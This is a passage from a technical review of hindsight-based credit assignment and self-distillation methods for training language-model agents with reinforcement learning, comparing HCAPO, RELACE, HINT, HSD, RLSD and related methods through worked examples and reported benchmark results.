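| Select size 9 | 0.625 | 0.9375 | 1.50 | 1.07 | 10.20 |
| Buy | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 10.88 |

The search doubled the chance of success, but HCAPO gives it the lowest weight. There are many ways to word a query, so any one wording has a low probability even in hindsight. Clicking "Buy" gets the highest weight because there is little else to do once the right size is selected. In contrast, the search has the highest exact ratio and the purchase has the lowest. The exact ratios are all above 1 because every action helped, but dividing by the attempt's own average puts some actions below 1 unless all the scores are equal.

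The original probability is easy to obtain because a language model can score one message without listing the others. Tan and colleagues call it intractable because there are so many possible messages, but HCAPO's policy update already requires the original log-probabilities of the agent's tokens to measure how far the new policy has moved from the old one.

### Counting the action's effect twice

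Even with an exact ratio, HCAPO would differ from Theorem 1, which averages over attempts that start with any action. HCAPO instead multiplies the ratio by the return of the attempt that took the action. The papers on these methods do not give the size of the resulting error, but it is easy to calculate in the two-action example.

Theorem 1 uses all 100 attempts for both actions and gives the correct Q values, 0.6 for a and 0.2 for b. HCAPO's estimate for a uses only the 50 attempts that took a, of which 30 succeeded, and its estimate for b uses the other 50, of which 10 succeeded. With the exact ratios of 1.5 and 0.5, the results are:

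- For a, 30 × 1.5 / 50 = 0.9.
- For b, 10 × 0.5 / 50 = 0.1.

The average return after an action is already Q, so multiplying it by Q/V gives Q²/V. *TreeHCA* (Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues, 2026) states the condition that HCAPO violates. In its version of the theorem, the ratio recovers the value of one action by multiplying returns from the policy's attempts in general.

Within a single state the order of the actions survives, because they all share the same V and squaring preserves the order of positive numbers. The scale does not survive. Writing Q as V + A, where A is the advantage, gives

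Q²/V = V + 2A + A²/V

When A is small compared with V, the error roughly doubles every advantage, and standardising the scores removes this common factor. The last term becomes large when success is rare. If V is 0.02 and Q is 0.10, Q²/V is 0.50, so an advantage of 0.08 is estimated as 0.48. Clipping ρ to at most 1.2 limits the action's average score to 0.12. For a and b, the clipped averages would be 0.72 and 0.16.

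Across different states, the scores can even rank actions in a different order from their Q-values. An action with Q = 0.5 in a state with V = 0.5 scores 0.5, but an action with Q = 0.4 in a state with V = 0.2 scores 0.8. This affects HCAPO, which standardises scores from different states together.

HCAPO also loses one of the original method's main benefits. It scores only the messages in each attempt, so it can't use successes that began with b to score a.

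### Scoring the action in both contexts

*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, October 2026) restores the missing denominator. It computes the length-normalised score with τ = 1 in both the original context and a hindsight context that includes the attempt's final observation, then divides the hindsight score by the original one. The extra scoring takes little time. In a WebShop timing run, the hindsight pass took 6.85 of the 86 seconds in an average training iteration, while generating the attempts took 49.

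RELACE then divides each ratio by the average ratio in the attempt and clips the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. In the successful purchase, the exact ratios average 1.45. The search gets a weight of 1.20 (clipped from 1.38), opening the product gets 0.83, selecting size 9 gets 1.03 and buying gets 0.80 (clipped from 0.76). The actions are now in the correct order, but two helpful ones still have weights below 1. Because each weight also depends on the rest of the attempt, the same selection of size 9 would get 1.20 in an attempt with an average ratio of 1.1.

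The remaining steps are:

1. Multiply each weight by the discounted return, and average the result with the next turn's, as in HCAPO's smoothing.
2. Group the turns in which attempts at the same task reached the same observed state, as in the GiGPO method of Feng and colleagues. Observations count as the same if their text is at least 95% similar.
3. Subtract the group's mean from each weighted return and divide by the group's standard deviation. A turn with no match gets zero.
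4. Apply HCAPO's mask to successful attempts, add the GRPO advantage, and give the total to every token in the message.

RELACE also multiplies the ratio by the return of the attempt that took the action, so it has the same Q²/V problem. Chakrabarti and Indurthi note that the theorem averages over attempts starting with any action, and that it does not make their estimates unbiased. The error matters less than in HCAPO because RELACE compares actions within one state, which avoids changes in the ranking of actions from different states.

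The discount has a much stronger effect in RELACE, which uses γ = 0.6. Suppose two attempts succeed from the same page, and one needs an extra turn. If the faster attempt's return is 1, the slower one's is 0.6. The most favourable weight raises the slower attempt's return to only 0.72, while the least favourable weight lowers the faster attempt's return to 0.80. Before smoothing, the faster attempt therefore scores higher whatever the hindsight ratios are.

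The scores recorded during training also differ from true hindsight probabilities. An outcome carries information about the actions that led to it, so learning the outcome should, on average, make the agent's actual actions at least as probable as before. In a WebShop run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the average score over the first 50 training steps was 0.921 in the original context but 0.279 in the hindsight context. The hindsight average rose to 0.785 by the last 10 of the 200 steps, still below the score in the original context. A likely reason is that the hindsight prompt replaces the user's request with an instruction to reach the final page, which can change a message's probability regardless of how useful the message was.

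Dividing by the attempt's average hides any such shift that affects all turns equally. It also fixes the mean weight at 1 before clipping. Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe the mean weight as stable because it stayed between 0.9966 and 1.0011, but because of the division, this stability is weak evidence of the scores' quality.

### Failures get no hindsight credit

Both methods multiply the return by the hindsight weight. If the return is 0, every turn's weighted return is also 0, as Chakrabarti and Indurthi acknowledge, and smoothing still gives 0. Even if the self-teacher sharply lowers the probability of selecting size 8 in the failed purchase, multiplying by a return of 0 discards that information.

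HCAPO then calculates the step-level advantage of each turn in the failure by subtracting the mean from zero and dividing by the standard deviation. If these statistics cover all turns, the good search gets the same penalty as choosing the wrong size. If HCAPO calculates them separately for each turn number, the penalty varies with the turn's position but still doesn't depend on what the agent did there.

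RELACE can give different credit to different turns of a failed attempt because it compares them with different groups. If other attempts selected size 9 on the same product page and succeeded, selecting size 8 falls below that group's average. But this information comes from the other attempts' outcomes, and GiGPO would use it without hindsight scoring. The good search still gets a penalty if any other attempt succeeded, because all eight attempts start on the same page and the failed attempt's return of 0 is then below the average there.

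When all eight attempts fail, every weighted return is zero, so every advantage is zero too, as in GRPO. When all eight succeed, the GRPO advantage is zero, but the weighted returns still differ, so the step-level part can reinforce some actions. Hindsight weighting can therefore provide a training signal from groups that succeed completely late in training, when the agent usually succeeds, but not from groups that fail completely early on.

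In *GraphHCA*, Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) use the logarithm of the hindsight ratio as the step's reward, instead of multiplying by the attempt's return. They assume that each action has one definite result and that the chance of success depends only on the current state. An action's Q is then the V of the state it leads to, so the hindsight ratio is V after the action divided by V before it. With the true values from the failed purchase, the good search would earn ln(0.50 / 0.25) = +0.69 and selecting size 8 would earn ln(0.10 / 0.60) = −1.79, even though both belong to the same attempt.

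GraphHCA estimates V by merging the group's attempts into a graph of states and working backwards from the successes and failures, with a discount for longer routes. Zhu and colleagues measured this at about 0.14 seconds per training iteration, compared with about 10 seconds for HCAPO's credit assignment. The estimate depends on attempts passing through the same states, and it still gives no signal if the whole group fails.

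### What the ablations isolate

Tan and colleagues ran an ablation to see how much HCAPO's step-level part contributes, varying its weight, ω, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld. The success rate rose from 72.8% at ω = 0 to 79.7% at 0.2, 84.4% at 0.5 and 87.0% at 1. Each figure averages three runs, with standard deviations between 3.4 and 4.8 points.

The trend supports the step-level part as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the hindsight ratio, because that part also includes the discount, the standardisation and the mask, and there is no run with ρ fixed at 1. The ω = 0 baseline is probably not a new run, since its results exactly match the GRPO results that Tan and colleagues took from Feng and colleagues, down to the scores for each type of chore. Published GRPO results for this model on ALFWorld vary considerably, with Zhu and colleagues listing 71.1% and Chakrabarti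 and Indurthi 77.9%.

Smoothing raised HCAPO's success rate on ALFWorld from 91.4% to 96.9% with the 7-billion-parameter model, but only from 87.0% to 87.2% with the smaller model. The larger gain fits the concern that hindsight scores undervalue preparatory actions, because smoothing passes credit back to them from the next step. Tan and colleagues did not test HCAPO without the mask or with the true denominator.

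Chakrabarti and Indurthi tested the denominator more directly, on WebShop. Their variants differ in how they weight the action's own return and the returns they compare it with:

| Variant | Weight on the action's return | Weight on the comparison group | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | None | None | 73.8% |
| Hindsight score only | Hindsight score | Hindsight score | 75.8% |
| Ratio on one side | Normalised ratio | None | 60.9% (peak) |
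| RELACE | Normalised ratio | Normalised ratio | 79.4% |

RELACE beat the hindsight-score variant, which omits the original-context denominator, by 3.65 points, but this is weak evidence that the denominator helps. The variant's 75.78% success rate corresponds to 97 successes in 128 tasks, which suggests a single evaluation of a single run, and the standard error for that many tasks is nearly 4 points. The variant as described also doesn't divide the hindsight score by the attempt's average, so it is not a reproduction of HCAPO.

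RELACE's 5.6-point lead over GiGPO may not come from the hindsight scores alone, because the GiGPO baseline also used a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.6 and lacked the smoothing and the mask. The ablation does not include a version of RELACE with every hindsight weight set to 1, which would show how much the hindsight scores add.

The variant that applied the ratio only to the action's own return did much worse than GiGPO, even at its peak. Chakrabarti and Indurthi attribute this to comparing a weighted return with unweighted ones. Dividing by the standard deviation may have made the mismatch worse. If the attempts in a group succeed about equally fast, their unweighted returns are nearly identical, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it can turn a weight of 0.8 or 1.2 into a very large credit.

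## What should the model be shown when it looks back?

HCAPO and RELACE both show the self-teacher how an attempt ended. This takes little extra work because the environment has already produced the text, but the last page often doesn't show which earlier turns mattered. Other methods supply different information. The table applies the main options to the failed sneaker purchase, in which the agent chose size 8 instead of size 9.

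| Hindsight context | What the self-teacher might read | Extra cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | The last page, with size 8 in the order | Rescoring only | Reveals little about early turns |
| Correct answer | The right product and size 9 | An answer key | Gives no route to the answer |
| Successful attempt | A transcript of a purchase in size 9 | A long prompt and at least one success | Favours copying the transcript |
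| The attempt's later turns | The click on "Buy" and the failing score | A longer prompt | Mixes the effects of several actions |
| Environment's response | The page after the click, with size 8 selected | Rescoring only | Can name the action, or show a symptom without its cause |
| Written diagnosis | "The user asked for size 9" | A language-model call for each attempt | Can be wrong |
| Skill | "Check every option before buying" | A library of skills | Gives the same advice at every turn |

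Only the self-teacher reads this text.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

In mathematics, a common choice is to put the correct answer in the self-teacher's prompt. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (Li, Hong and Lan, 2026) measured how much the added text changes the log-probabilities of the student's tokens, using 1,024 attempts per benchmark from an 8-billion-parameter model. A full worked solution changed them by an average of 0.90 on one benchmark and 0.53 on another. The answer alone changed them by 0.089 on a set of numerical problems and by 0.039 on AIME, a US competition whose answers are whole numbers below 1,000. Most of the visible change came near the end, where the student states its answer.

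Li, Hong and Lan explain this by noting that an answer with K possible values carries at most ln K nats of information about the whole attempt. AIME answers have 1,000 possible values, so the limit is ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats, or about 0.014 nats per token for an attempt of roughly 500 tokens.

The limit is correct, but an answer may still hold enough information to assign credit. The exact hindsight ratio conditions only on success, which has two possible values and therefore carries at most ln 2 = 0.69 units of information, a tenth of the limit for an AIME answer. It is harder to work out how each token changes the chance of reaching that answer, and a three-digit number gives the model little help with this in the middle of a solution. A larger change in probability does not necessarily mean better credit either, because a worked solution also shifts the probabilities of tokens that only word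 the same step differently.

Hindsight Self-Distillation (HSD) is a path-conditioned method. It shows the self-teacher the answer together with a successful attempt at the same problem from the current group, and trains the student to match the self-teacher's token probabilities. GRPO generates these attempts anyway, so HSD needs no extra sampling. If no other attempt in the group succeeded, the self-teacher sees the answer alone.

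Suppose a failed attempt and a successful one begin with the same words. Showing the self-teacher the successful attempt hardly changes its predictions while the two attempts match. Where they diverge, the self-teacher gives more probability to the successful attempt's next token and less to the failed attempt's. After that, the successful attempt fits the text less and less, and its effect fades over the next 15 to 20 tokens. Across 512 failed attempts, about 55% of the credit measured around the split fell within eight tokens of it, compared with 19% for a self-teacher given only the answer.

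The split between a failed and a successful attempt is the first token that differs, which may not be the first mistake. On AIME 2025 failures, the median shared opening was 58 tokens, in attempts of up to 4,096 tokens. Two solutions that diverge so early may differ only in wording. The theory partly justifies training at the split anyway, because a successful attempt is a random draw from the success-conditioned policy. Over many draws, the successful attempts' tokens at the split push the student towards the ideal probabilities, but a single draw is not enough to conclude that the failed attempt's token was any worse.

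The experiment trained two sizes of Qwen3 model on mathematics and code for 1,500 steps, with groups of eight. These are the average success rates on AIME 2025:

| Training method | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 21.6% | 34.5% |
| Self-distillation with the answer | 24.4% | 37.1% |
| GRPO plus self-distillation with the answer | 25.7% | 38.6% |
| HSD | 28.1% | 41.7% |

AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so the smaller model's gain of 6.5 points over GRPO is about two problems. On HumanEval+, a coding test that the models already did well on, HSD beat GRPO by 1.4 points with the smaller model and 1.0 with the larger one. The answer-only self-teacher also beat GRPO, despite its weak signal.

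A related method that used worked solutions from the training data scored 23.5% with the smaller model, slightly below the answer-only self-teacher. In 87% of the failures examined, the worked solution shared no opening words with the student's attempt. This fits the idea that a successful attempt helps more when the policy itself generated it.

HSD can help least on the hardest problems, because failed attempts there are less likely to have a successful peer. With success rate p and group size G, the share of attempts that fail but have a successful peer is (1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)). For groups of eight, this is 65% at p = 0.25 but only 29% at p = 0.05. HSD is also slower. With the smaller model, each training step takes 24.1 seconds, compared with 20.6 for self-distillation with the answer alone and 11.2 for GRPO. Li, Hong and Lan did not test agents that act over several turns.

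### When a demonstration makes an agent worse

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such agents in *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight*, mainly on the retail part of τ-bench. There, a customer-service agent uses tools to change orders for a simulated customer, and success depends on the final contents of a database. At every turn, they showed the self-teacher a complete successful demonstration of the same task, which another model had produced in advance. Training on the self-teacher's scores lowered the success rate of a 4-billion-parameter agent from 27.2% to 22.5%, and that of a 30-billion-parameter agent from 33.6% to 26.1%.

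Liu and colleagues conclude that the self-teacher rewarded actions for matching the demonstration, whether or not they suited the student's situation. In the sneaker errand, for instance, a demonstration might open a product that the student's search did not list. In customer service, it might contain an order number that the customer has not yet given the student.

HSD's success with a similar context is consistent with this, because its examples came from the student's own policy and a mathematics problem has no environment that changes with each action. Liu and colleagues did not try demonstrations by the student itself, so their result does not show how much of the harm came from seeing later actions and how much from imitating another model's habits.

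Their alternative, HINT, turns the finished attempt into a short diagnosis of each turn:

1. The agent makes one attempt and receives its reward.
2. A reflector, by default the same model with a different prompt, reads the whole attempt and its outcome. It writes a diagnosis for each turn and adds a corrected action if the correction is unambiguous. It may use later events to recognise a delayed consequence, but the prompt forbids copying later actions or observations into the diagnosis.
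3. For each turn separately, the self-teacher reads the original history, the environment's response to that turn, the final outcome and the diagnosis. It then scores the tokens the student originally wrote, and the student learns to match its probabilities.

In one attempt, the agent invented a customer's name instead of asking for it, then used a tool that looks customers up by name and postcode. The tool returned only "user not found". The self-teacher differed from the student mainly on the invented name when it was given this reply alone, and mainly on the choice of tool when it was also given the diagnosis. Across all turns with a wrong tool, the tool's name accounted for 2.2% of the difference between student and self-teacher when the self-teacher had only the environment's response, and 37.6% under HINT.

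The 4-billion-parameter agent reached these success rates:

| Training | τ-bench retail | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2% | 21.8% |
| Self-teacher with a demonstration | 22.5% | 17.4% |
| Self-teacher with the environment's response | 30.4% | 37.5% |
| HINT | 34.9% | 68.8% |
| GRPO | 33.2% | 65.0% |

The figures for HINT and GRPO are averages of three runs, while the other trained agents had one run each. HINT's 1.7-point lead over GRPO on the 115 retail test tasks could be due to chance, but its 12.4-point lead over the demonstration is much harder to attribute to chance. Most of the gain came from the diagnosis, since a self-teacher that saw only the diagnosis produced an agent that scored 33.9%. HINT also made one attempt per task, compared with GRPO's eight, and used about half the computing time. It can learn from a task on which every attempt fails because it does not compare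 attempts with each other.

One of the researchers checked 75 of the diagnoses and judged 58.6% correct, 9.3% partly correct, 17.3% incorrect and 14.7% too empty to use. Some mentioned information from later turns despite the rule against it. When Liu and colleagues trained the agent to imitate the corrected actions directly, it reached only 29.1%. Direct imitation trains the agent to copy wrong corrections, whereas in HINT a wrong correction only shifts the self-teacher's probabilities for one turn.

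### The immediate response or the later turns?

Later turns can reveal effects of an action that are not visible straight away. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) tests this by asking a model to score the progress each action made while showing it more and more of the attempt. It reports that the ranking of actions moved further from the original as the model saw more. In a household task, a repeated "look" command scored low throughout because the repetition was obvious from the start, while some other actions that had scored low gained credit. The changed rankings are not necessarily more accurate.

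Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *What and When to Distill*, compared the sources by training agents with each of them. Their selective hindsight method, SERL, lets the reward decide whether to reinforce an action and mainly uses the self-teacher to adjust the size of the update. It applies hindsight only to the tokens of the command itself, leaving out the agent's reasoning. The success rates are for a 7-billion-parameter model:

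| Hindsight context | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 75.3% | 64.1% |
| Immediate response | 90.0% | 80.1% |
| Next observation | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| Later turns | 83.1% | 76.6% |
| Successful attempt and immediate response | 90.4% | 81.3% |
| Successful attempt, later turns and immediate response | 76.1% | 77.0% |

Adding the later turns to the best combination lowered success on both benchmarks. Li, Lyu and colleagues argue that the immediate response is a consequence of the action being scored, while later turns contain consequences of other actions. The ranking of the rows is somewhat uncertain because the table does not report variation between runs. The 13.4-point gap between the immediate response and the next observation in ALFWorld is also surprising, because the two should overlap heavily.

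In SERL, showing the model successful attempts along with the immediate response did no harm. The method limits how much hindsight can change an update, which may explain why it avoided the damage that Liu and colleagues saw.

Written judgements worked only when a capable model wrote them. When the large model Kimi-K2.6 summarised each attempt, the agent scored 86.7% on ALFWorld and 78.1% on WebShop. With summaries from the 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers were training, the agent scored 76.4% and 69.2%. Li, Lyu and colleagues suspect that long WebShop pages did not fit in the smaller model's context window.

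They also tried attaching feedback to groups of similar states instead of to every turn. This made little difference to WebShop success, which fell from 80.1% to 79.3% with the immediate response alone and rose from 81.3% to 81.9% with a successful attempt as well.

### Giving feedback only where it is needed

Most turns in a failed attempt may be sensible, so writing feedback on all of them wastes computing time. HINT-SD, a separate method from HINT, has the current model read a failed attempt, pick at most three turns that contributed to the failure and write a correction for each. The student then learns from the self-teacher on those turns only. Yeo, Choi and colleagues tested the method in *HINT-SD* (2026) with a 4-billion-parameter model on BFCL v3, which requires several rounds of function calls, and AppWorld, in which an agent operates simulated apps.

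HINT-SD averaged a success rate of 41.9% on BFCL v3, compared with 31.6% for GRPO, 30.8% for self-distillation over the whole failed attempt, and 28.3% for a method that produced feedback on every turn. On AppWorld it reached 18.5%, compared with 9.7% for the best of these alternatives. A training step took 37 seconds, compared with 85 seconds for the method with feedback on every turn.

A correction is evidently more useful next to the decision it concerns. In a separate test, Yeo and colleagues took one correction for each failed attempt and either put it at the start of a new attempt or replayed the old attempt and inserted the correction just before the chosen turn. Compared with attempts without feedback, success on BFCL v3 rose by 2.7 points with the correction at the start and 8.7 points with it before the chosen turn. On AppWorld, the gains were 0.4 and 2.2 points.

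Finding that decision is harder when the mistake produces no error message. Yeo and colleagues compared the chosen turns with those that GPT-5.4-mini picked from the same attempts. The choices matched exactly for 85.4% of explicit execution errors but only 57.4% of errors in reasoning or in keeping track of the situation. Allowing a difference of one turn raised these figures to 92.6% and 85.1%.

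AHEAD gives the self-teacher two kinds of feedback on a failed attempt. On every turn, the self-teacher reads the environment's response, which requires no extra model call. An external language model, Claude Opus 4.7 in the main experiments, also identifies the turns with critical errors and writes a hint about what the agent should have done there. A response such as "Nothing happens" shows that a command failed, while a hint can include where to look instead, such as on the dining table. Successful attempts keep their ordinary GRPO credit.

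*AHEAD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.5% success on ALFWorld and 83.6% on WebShop with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 81.2% and 72.6% for GRPO. Skill-SD, which gives the self-teacher general written skills, reached 85.1% and 76.5%. Removing the hints lowered AHEAD's ALFWorld result to 87.5%, and removing the environment's responses lowered it to 89.8%.

These results support using both sources, but they do not test the allocation, because no version of AHEAD wrote hints for every turn. The gain is also surprisingly large, given that the method's settings let hindsight change a token's credit by at most 10%, and only during the first 50 of 150 training steps. Jin and colleagues took the baseline scores from an earlier paper, so some of the difference may come from the training setup.

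The hint writer need not be the strongest model available. Four writers led to ALFWorld success rates of 81.2% to 89.1% with a 3-billion-parameter agent, and 67.2% to 68.0% with a 1.7-billion-parameter agent. All four writers were large models, however, and AHEAD's dependence on them is a drawback that HINT and HINT-SD avoid by default.

### When the context gives away the action

The environment's response can also distort the score because it often reveals what the agent just did. In an example from *Trajectory-Relative Hindsight Distillation for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent writes "take apple 1 from cabinet 1", and the self-teacher then reads "You pick up apple 1 from cabinet 1" before scoring that command. This makes the command easy to predict, whether or not the task required the apple.

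In the failed purchase, the student gave size 8 a probability of 0.375. If the next page shows that size 8 is selected, the self-teacher may give it a probability near 1, making the likelihood gap about ln(1 / 0.375) = +0.98. The exact value for this mistake is ln(0.10 / 0.60) = −1.79, so the estimate has the wrong sign. Rarer actions get an even larger bonus. This is the language-model version of the problem that Meulemans and colleagues proved for future states that record the agent's actions. An invalid command returns only "Nothing happens", which names no action, so the score may separate valid from invalid commands more than useful from useless ones.

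Designers exclude several kinds of text to limit this:

- **The action itself.** The full history after a turn contains the action, so *SkillFlow* (2026) scores it using the earlier history and the tool's response. The response can still echo the action.
- **The agent's own answer.** *HiMPO* (2026) scores the notes an agent writes to its memory, and shows the scoring model the correct outcome instead of the answer the agent gave. Otherwise, notes that led to a wrong answer could look relevant because they predict that answer. HiMPO also compares each note with those from other attempts at the same step, which removes any boost they all share.
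- **Later actions.** HINT keeps them out of its diagnoses and scores each turn in a separate prompt, so the feedback on one turn cannot reveal another.
- **The mistake, word for word.** A critique that quotes an error can make the self-teacher more likely to repeat it.

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, observed the last problem in math experiments. A larger model wrote critiques of solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter student model. When a critique quoted a wrong step and then corrected it, the self-teacher endorsed nearly every token, including the error. When a critique confirmed a correct solution without repeating it, the self-teacher disfavoured much of the solution, because it didn't have the student's wording to follow. Kara and Ersoy suspect the cause is induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a repeated phrase the way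 it continued before.

Their solution is to have the critic copy the student's correct steps, replace the first wrong step and continue from there. The self-teacher then favors the copied steps and strongly penalizes the error. The copying is deliberate, and the critic's choice of what to quote largely determines which steps get credit. Average accuracy reached 35.8%, compared with 30.6% when the self-teacher read a reference solution and 19.7% with GRPO. The test had only 30 problems, and each figure comes from the checkpoint that scored best on those same problems.

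### How much detail is useful?

Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, varied how abstract the information was while keeping the training method fixed for each model size. Besides the full solution and the bare answer, they tried three kinds of short hint. One named a strategy, another framed the problem without choosing a method, and the third gave only its category. The scores average the best results on three mathematics competitions:

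| Context | Average length of hint | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 657 tokens | 43.9% | 63.4% | 66.7% |
| Strategy | 39 tokens | 40.8% | 64.1% | 68.2% |
| Framing | 25 tokens | 42.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| Category | 18 tokens | 43.6% | 64.6% | 67.2% |
| Answer only | The answer itself | 42.1% | 63.6% | 66.8% |

The smallest model did best with the full solution, while the two larger ones did better with a short hint. Tian and colleagues suggest that a weaker model needs the worked steps, while a stronger one can reconstruct them and benefits from not being tied to one method. The differences are modest. Over three runs, framing and category beat the full solution by an average of 0.7 and 1.0 points at 4B and 0.3 and 0.5 points at 8B. The strategy hint's lead at 8B comes from a single run. On four other benchmarks, no single context was consistently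 best.

The full solution changed the self-teacher's initial predictions the most at every model size, but it did not produce the best 4B or 8B student. How much a context changes the probabilities is therefore a poor guide to its value. This also weakens Li, Hong and Lan's case against bare answers, which they based on small probability changes.

The category hint produced the most puzzling result. Eighteen tokens about the type of problem cannot show where a particular solution went wrong, so some of the improvement over the untrained model probably has another source. It may come from the self-teacher scoring the text in Qwen3's thinking mode, while the student wrote its solutions without that mode.

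## Should the reward or the hindsight score decide whether a token is reinforced?

Whatever input the self-teacher receives, each token gets a likelihood gap, which is the self-teacher's log-probability for that token minus the student's. The training method must then turn these gaps into token credits. The sign of a credit is its direction, which determines whether the update makes the token more or less likely, and the absolute value is its size.

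The failed sneaker purchase has a reward of 0, so GRPO discourages all four actions. An exact self-teacher's gaps are instead positive for the good search and for opening the right product, and negative for selecting size 8, which matches the true advantages. But a real self-teacher can be wrong, for example when the next page reveals the selected size, and a method that follows the gap's sign would then reinforce the mistake.

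### When the self-teacher sets the direction

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), in which the self-teacher sees a correct worked solution and the student does not. The student writes an attempt, both versions of the model give probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), works the same way, but its self-teacher sees a successful attempt at the same problem or feedback from the environment, such as a program's error message.

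Neither method multiplies a token's gradient by the attempt's reward. Instead they minimise a divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Let p(a) be the student's probability for token a at some position and q(a) the self-teacher's. One common choice is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D = Σₐ p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) )

To see how it assigns credit, hold the earlier text and the self-teacher's probabilities fixed and differentiate with respect to the student's weights. The derivative has two parts. One is the sum of ∇p(a) over all tokens, which is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The other, with its sign reversed because training reduces D, is

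−∇D = Σₐ p(a) × ln( q(a) / p(a) ) × ∇ ln p(a)

This is the policy-gradient formula with the likelihood gap in place of the advantage. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that also subtracts the average gap, which makes the credits average to zero without changing the average update.

On the page where the agent chooses a size, the student gives size 9 a probability of 0.625 and size 8 a probability of 0.375. An exact self-teacher gives them 0.9375 and 0.0625. The log-probability gaps between teacher and student are +0.41 for size 9 and −1.79 for size 8, and their average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is −0.42. Subtracting this average gives credits of +0.82 for size 9 and −1.37 for size 8. Other divergences lead to different formulas, but the self-teacher still determines the direction of the update.

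The gap can therefore reinforce a token in a failed attempt, which is an advantage if the self-teacher is right. It can also provide a signal when every attempt in a group fails, as long as the self-teacher has useful information. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO learned from fewer samples and reached higher final accuracy than strong reward-based methods in scientific reasoning, tool use and competitive programming. It also did better when the environment returned only a score, by using successful attempts as feedback on failed ones. When applied to single hard problems at test time, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling for the same chance of finding a solution.

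The weakness of letting the hindsight score decide is that nothing checks its sign. *Can We Trust the Teacher?* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a change in the prompt's wording could be enough to reverse it. In its hypothetical example, a step succeeds 80% of the time in a state where the overall chance of success is 50%. The student takes this step with probability 0.5, and an exact self-teacher would give it 0.8. If the self-teacher gives it 0.9 with one wording of the hidden information and 0.3 with another, the average of 0.6 is still above the student's 0.5, but training with the second wording would discourage a good step.

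### What the student cannot know

In April 2026, Yang, Qin and colleagues argued in *Self-Distilled RLVR* that matching the self-teacher is the wrong goal when the teacher has information the student will never see. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from an automatic check of the result.

Suppose the self-teacher reads a transcript of a successful sneaker purchase. Half of the possible transcripts begin with a search for "waterproof" sneakers and half with a search for "soft-soled" ones. For the first word of the search, the self-teacher assigns probability 0.9 to the word in its transcript and 0.1 to the other. The student cannot see the transcript, so the best it can do is assign 0.5 to each word. The average loss is still 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.37.

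Yang and colleagues prove the general version for forward KL, which swaps the roles of p and q in the formula above:

matching loss = distance from the self-teacher's average prediction + I(next token; hidden information | context)

The average is over all possible values of the hidden information. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the self-teacher's next token depends on that information. It does not depend on the student's weights, so training cannot reduce it. With reverse KL, the loss is lowest when the student's prediction is the normalized geometric mean of the self-teacher's predictions, but some loss still remains.

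This argument applies only when the hindsight context contains specific content, such as one particular solution. If the self-teacher receives only the fact that the attempt succeeded, the hidden information is always the same, so the mutual information is zero.

A loss that cannot reach zero does not necessarily harm training either. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the mutual information adds nothing to the average gradient. They are concerned about single updates, because each one uses a particular piece of hidden information that shifts it slightly away from the average gradient. These deviations average to zero, but their variance grows with the mutual information. Early in training, the useful part of the gradient is much larger than the deviations. Once the student is close to the self-teacher's average prediction, the deviations dominate, and Yang and colleagues argue that these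 deviations gradually teach the model to guess the hidden solution from the problem.

In their experiments, OPSD's validation accuracy peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Over 100 steps, the model increasingly referred to a solution that was not in its prompt. In one answer it wrote that "the reference solution says 'No'" and began rechecking its work because this contradicted its own calculation. Limiting the matching to one token at each position did not prevent this leakage. It was worst when the student learned only the self-teacher's most probable token, and mildest when the loss covered only the student's own most probable token.

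Mutual information is a doubtful explanation for that phrase. A self-teacher may mention the reference solution whichever one is in its prompt, so the phrase would remain likely after averaging over all possible solutions, and even an ideal student would learn it. If the training data contain only one solution per problem, the student could also memorise that solution. In both cases the harm comes from copying the self-teacher too faithfully rather than from random deviations.

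### When the reward sets the direction

RLSD, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, takes the direction from the reward and uses the likelihood gap only to adjust the size:

w = (self-teacher's probability / student's probability)^sign(A)

token credit = A × [ (1 − λ) + λ × clip(w, 0.8, 1.2) ]

A is the attempt's ordinary GRPO advantage, and λ sets how much the weight w matters. In a successful attempt, tokens the self-teacher favours get more credit. In a failed attempt, the exponent is −1, so tokens it favours get a smaller penalty and tokens it disfavours get a larger one. The expression in square brackets is always positive, so every token's credit has the same sign as A. The self-teacher receives only the correct final answer, and the method needs one extra scoring pass per attempt.

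The experiments start with λ = 0.5, which averages each clipped weight with 1. In the failed purchase, A is −0.58. With exact hindsight ratios, selecting size 8 has a weight of 6, which the clip reduces to 1.2, so its credit is −0.58 × 1.10 = −0.64. The good search has a weight of 0.5, which the clip raises to 0.8, so its credit is −0.58 × 0.90 = −0.52. RLSD therefore still discourages the good search, only slightly less than it discourages selecting the wrong size.

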